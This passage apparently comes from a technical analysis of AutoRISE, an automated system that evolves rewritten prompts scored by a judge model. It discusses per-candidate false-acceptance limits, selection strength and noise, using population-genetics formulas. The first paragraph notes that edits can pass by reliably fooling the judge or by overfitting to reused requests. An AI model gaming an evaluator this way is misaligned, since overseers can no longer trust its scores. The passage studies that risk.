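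The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so up to seven or eight useless edits could pass in AutoRISE's longest runs, which have 150 cycles. The limit also applies to success as scored by the judge, so an edit that reliably fools the judge passes like any real improvement. Reusing the same requests throughout the run adds another risk, because later edits can adapt to them. ZayxShawn does not cover this risk in its guarantee and tests it only by experiment.

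**Milder selection** raises *N*e but lowers the selection gradient. The two-standard-deviation standard alone favors stronger selection. With very noisy graded scores, for example, five-way tournaments need only half as many scored candidates as two-way tournaments. But this comparison again assumes constant variation, so milder selection is most useful in long runs whose rewriting model supplies few useful changes.

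Rattray and Shapiro's formula gives a rough idea of when selection is too strong. The population has to be 2.7 times as large as without noise when *βσ* = 1, and about 55 times as large when *βσ* = 2, although the formula is unreliable for selection that strong. Halving *β* roughly doubles the number of generations needed for the same progress. Even so, halving *βσ* from 2 to 1 would reduce the total number of scored candidates about tenfold, but halving it again to 0.5 would reduce the total by only about 6%.
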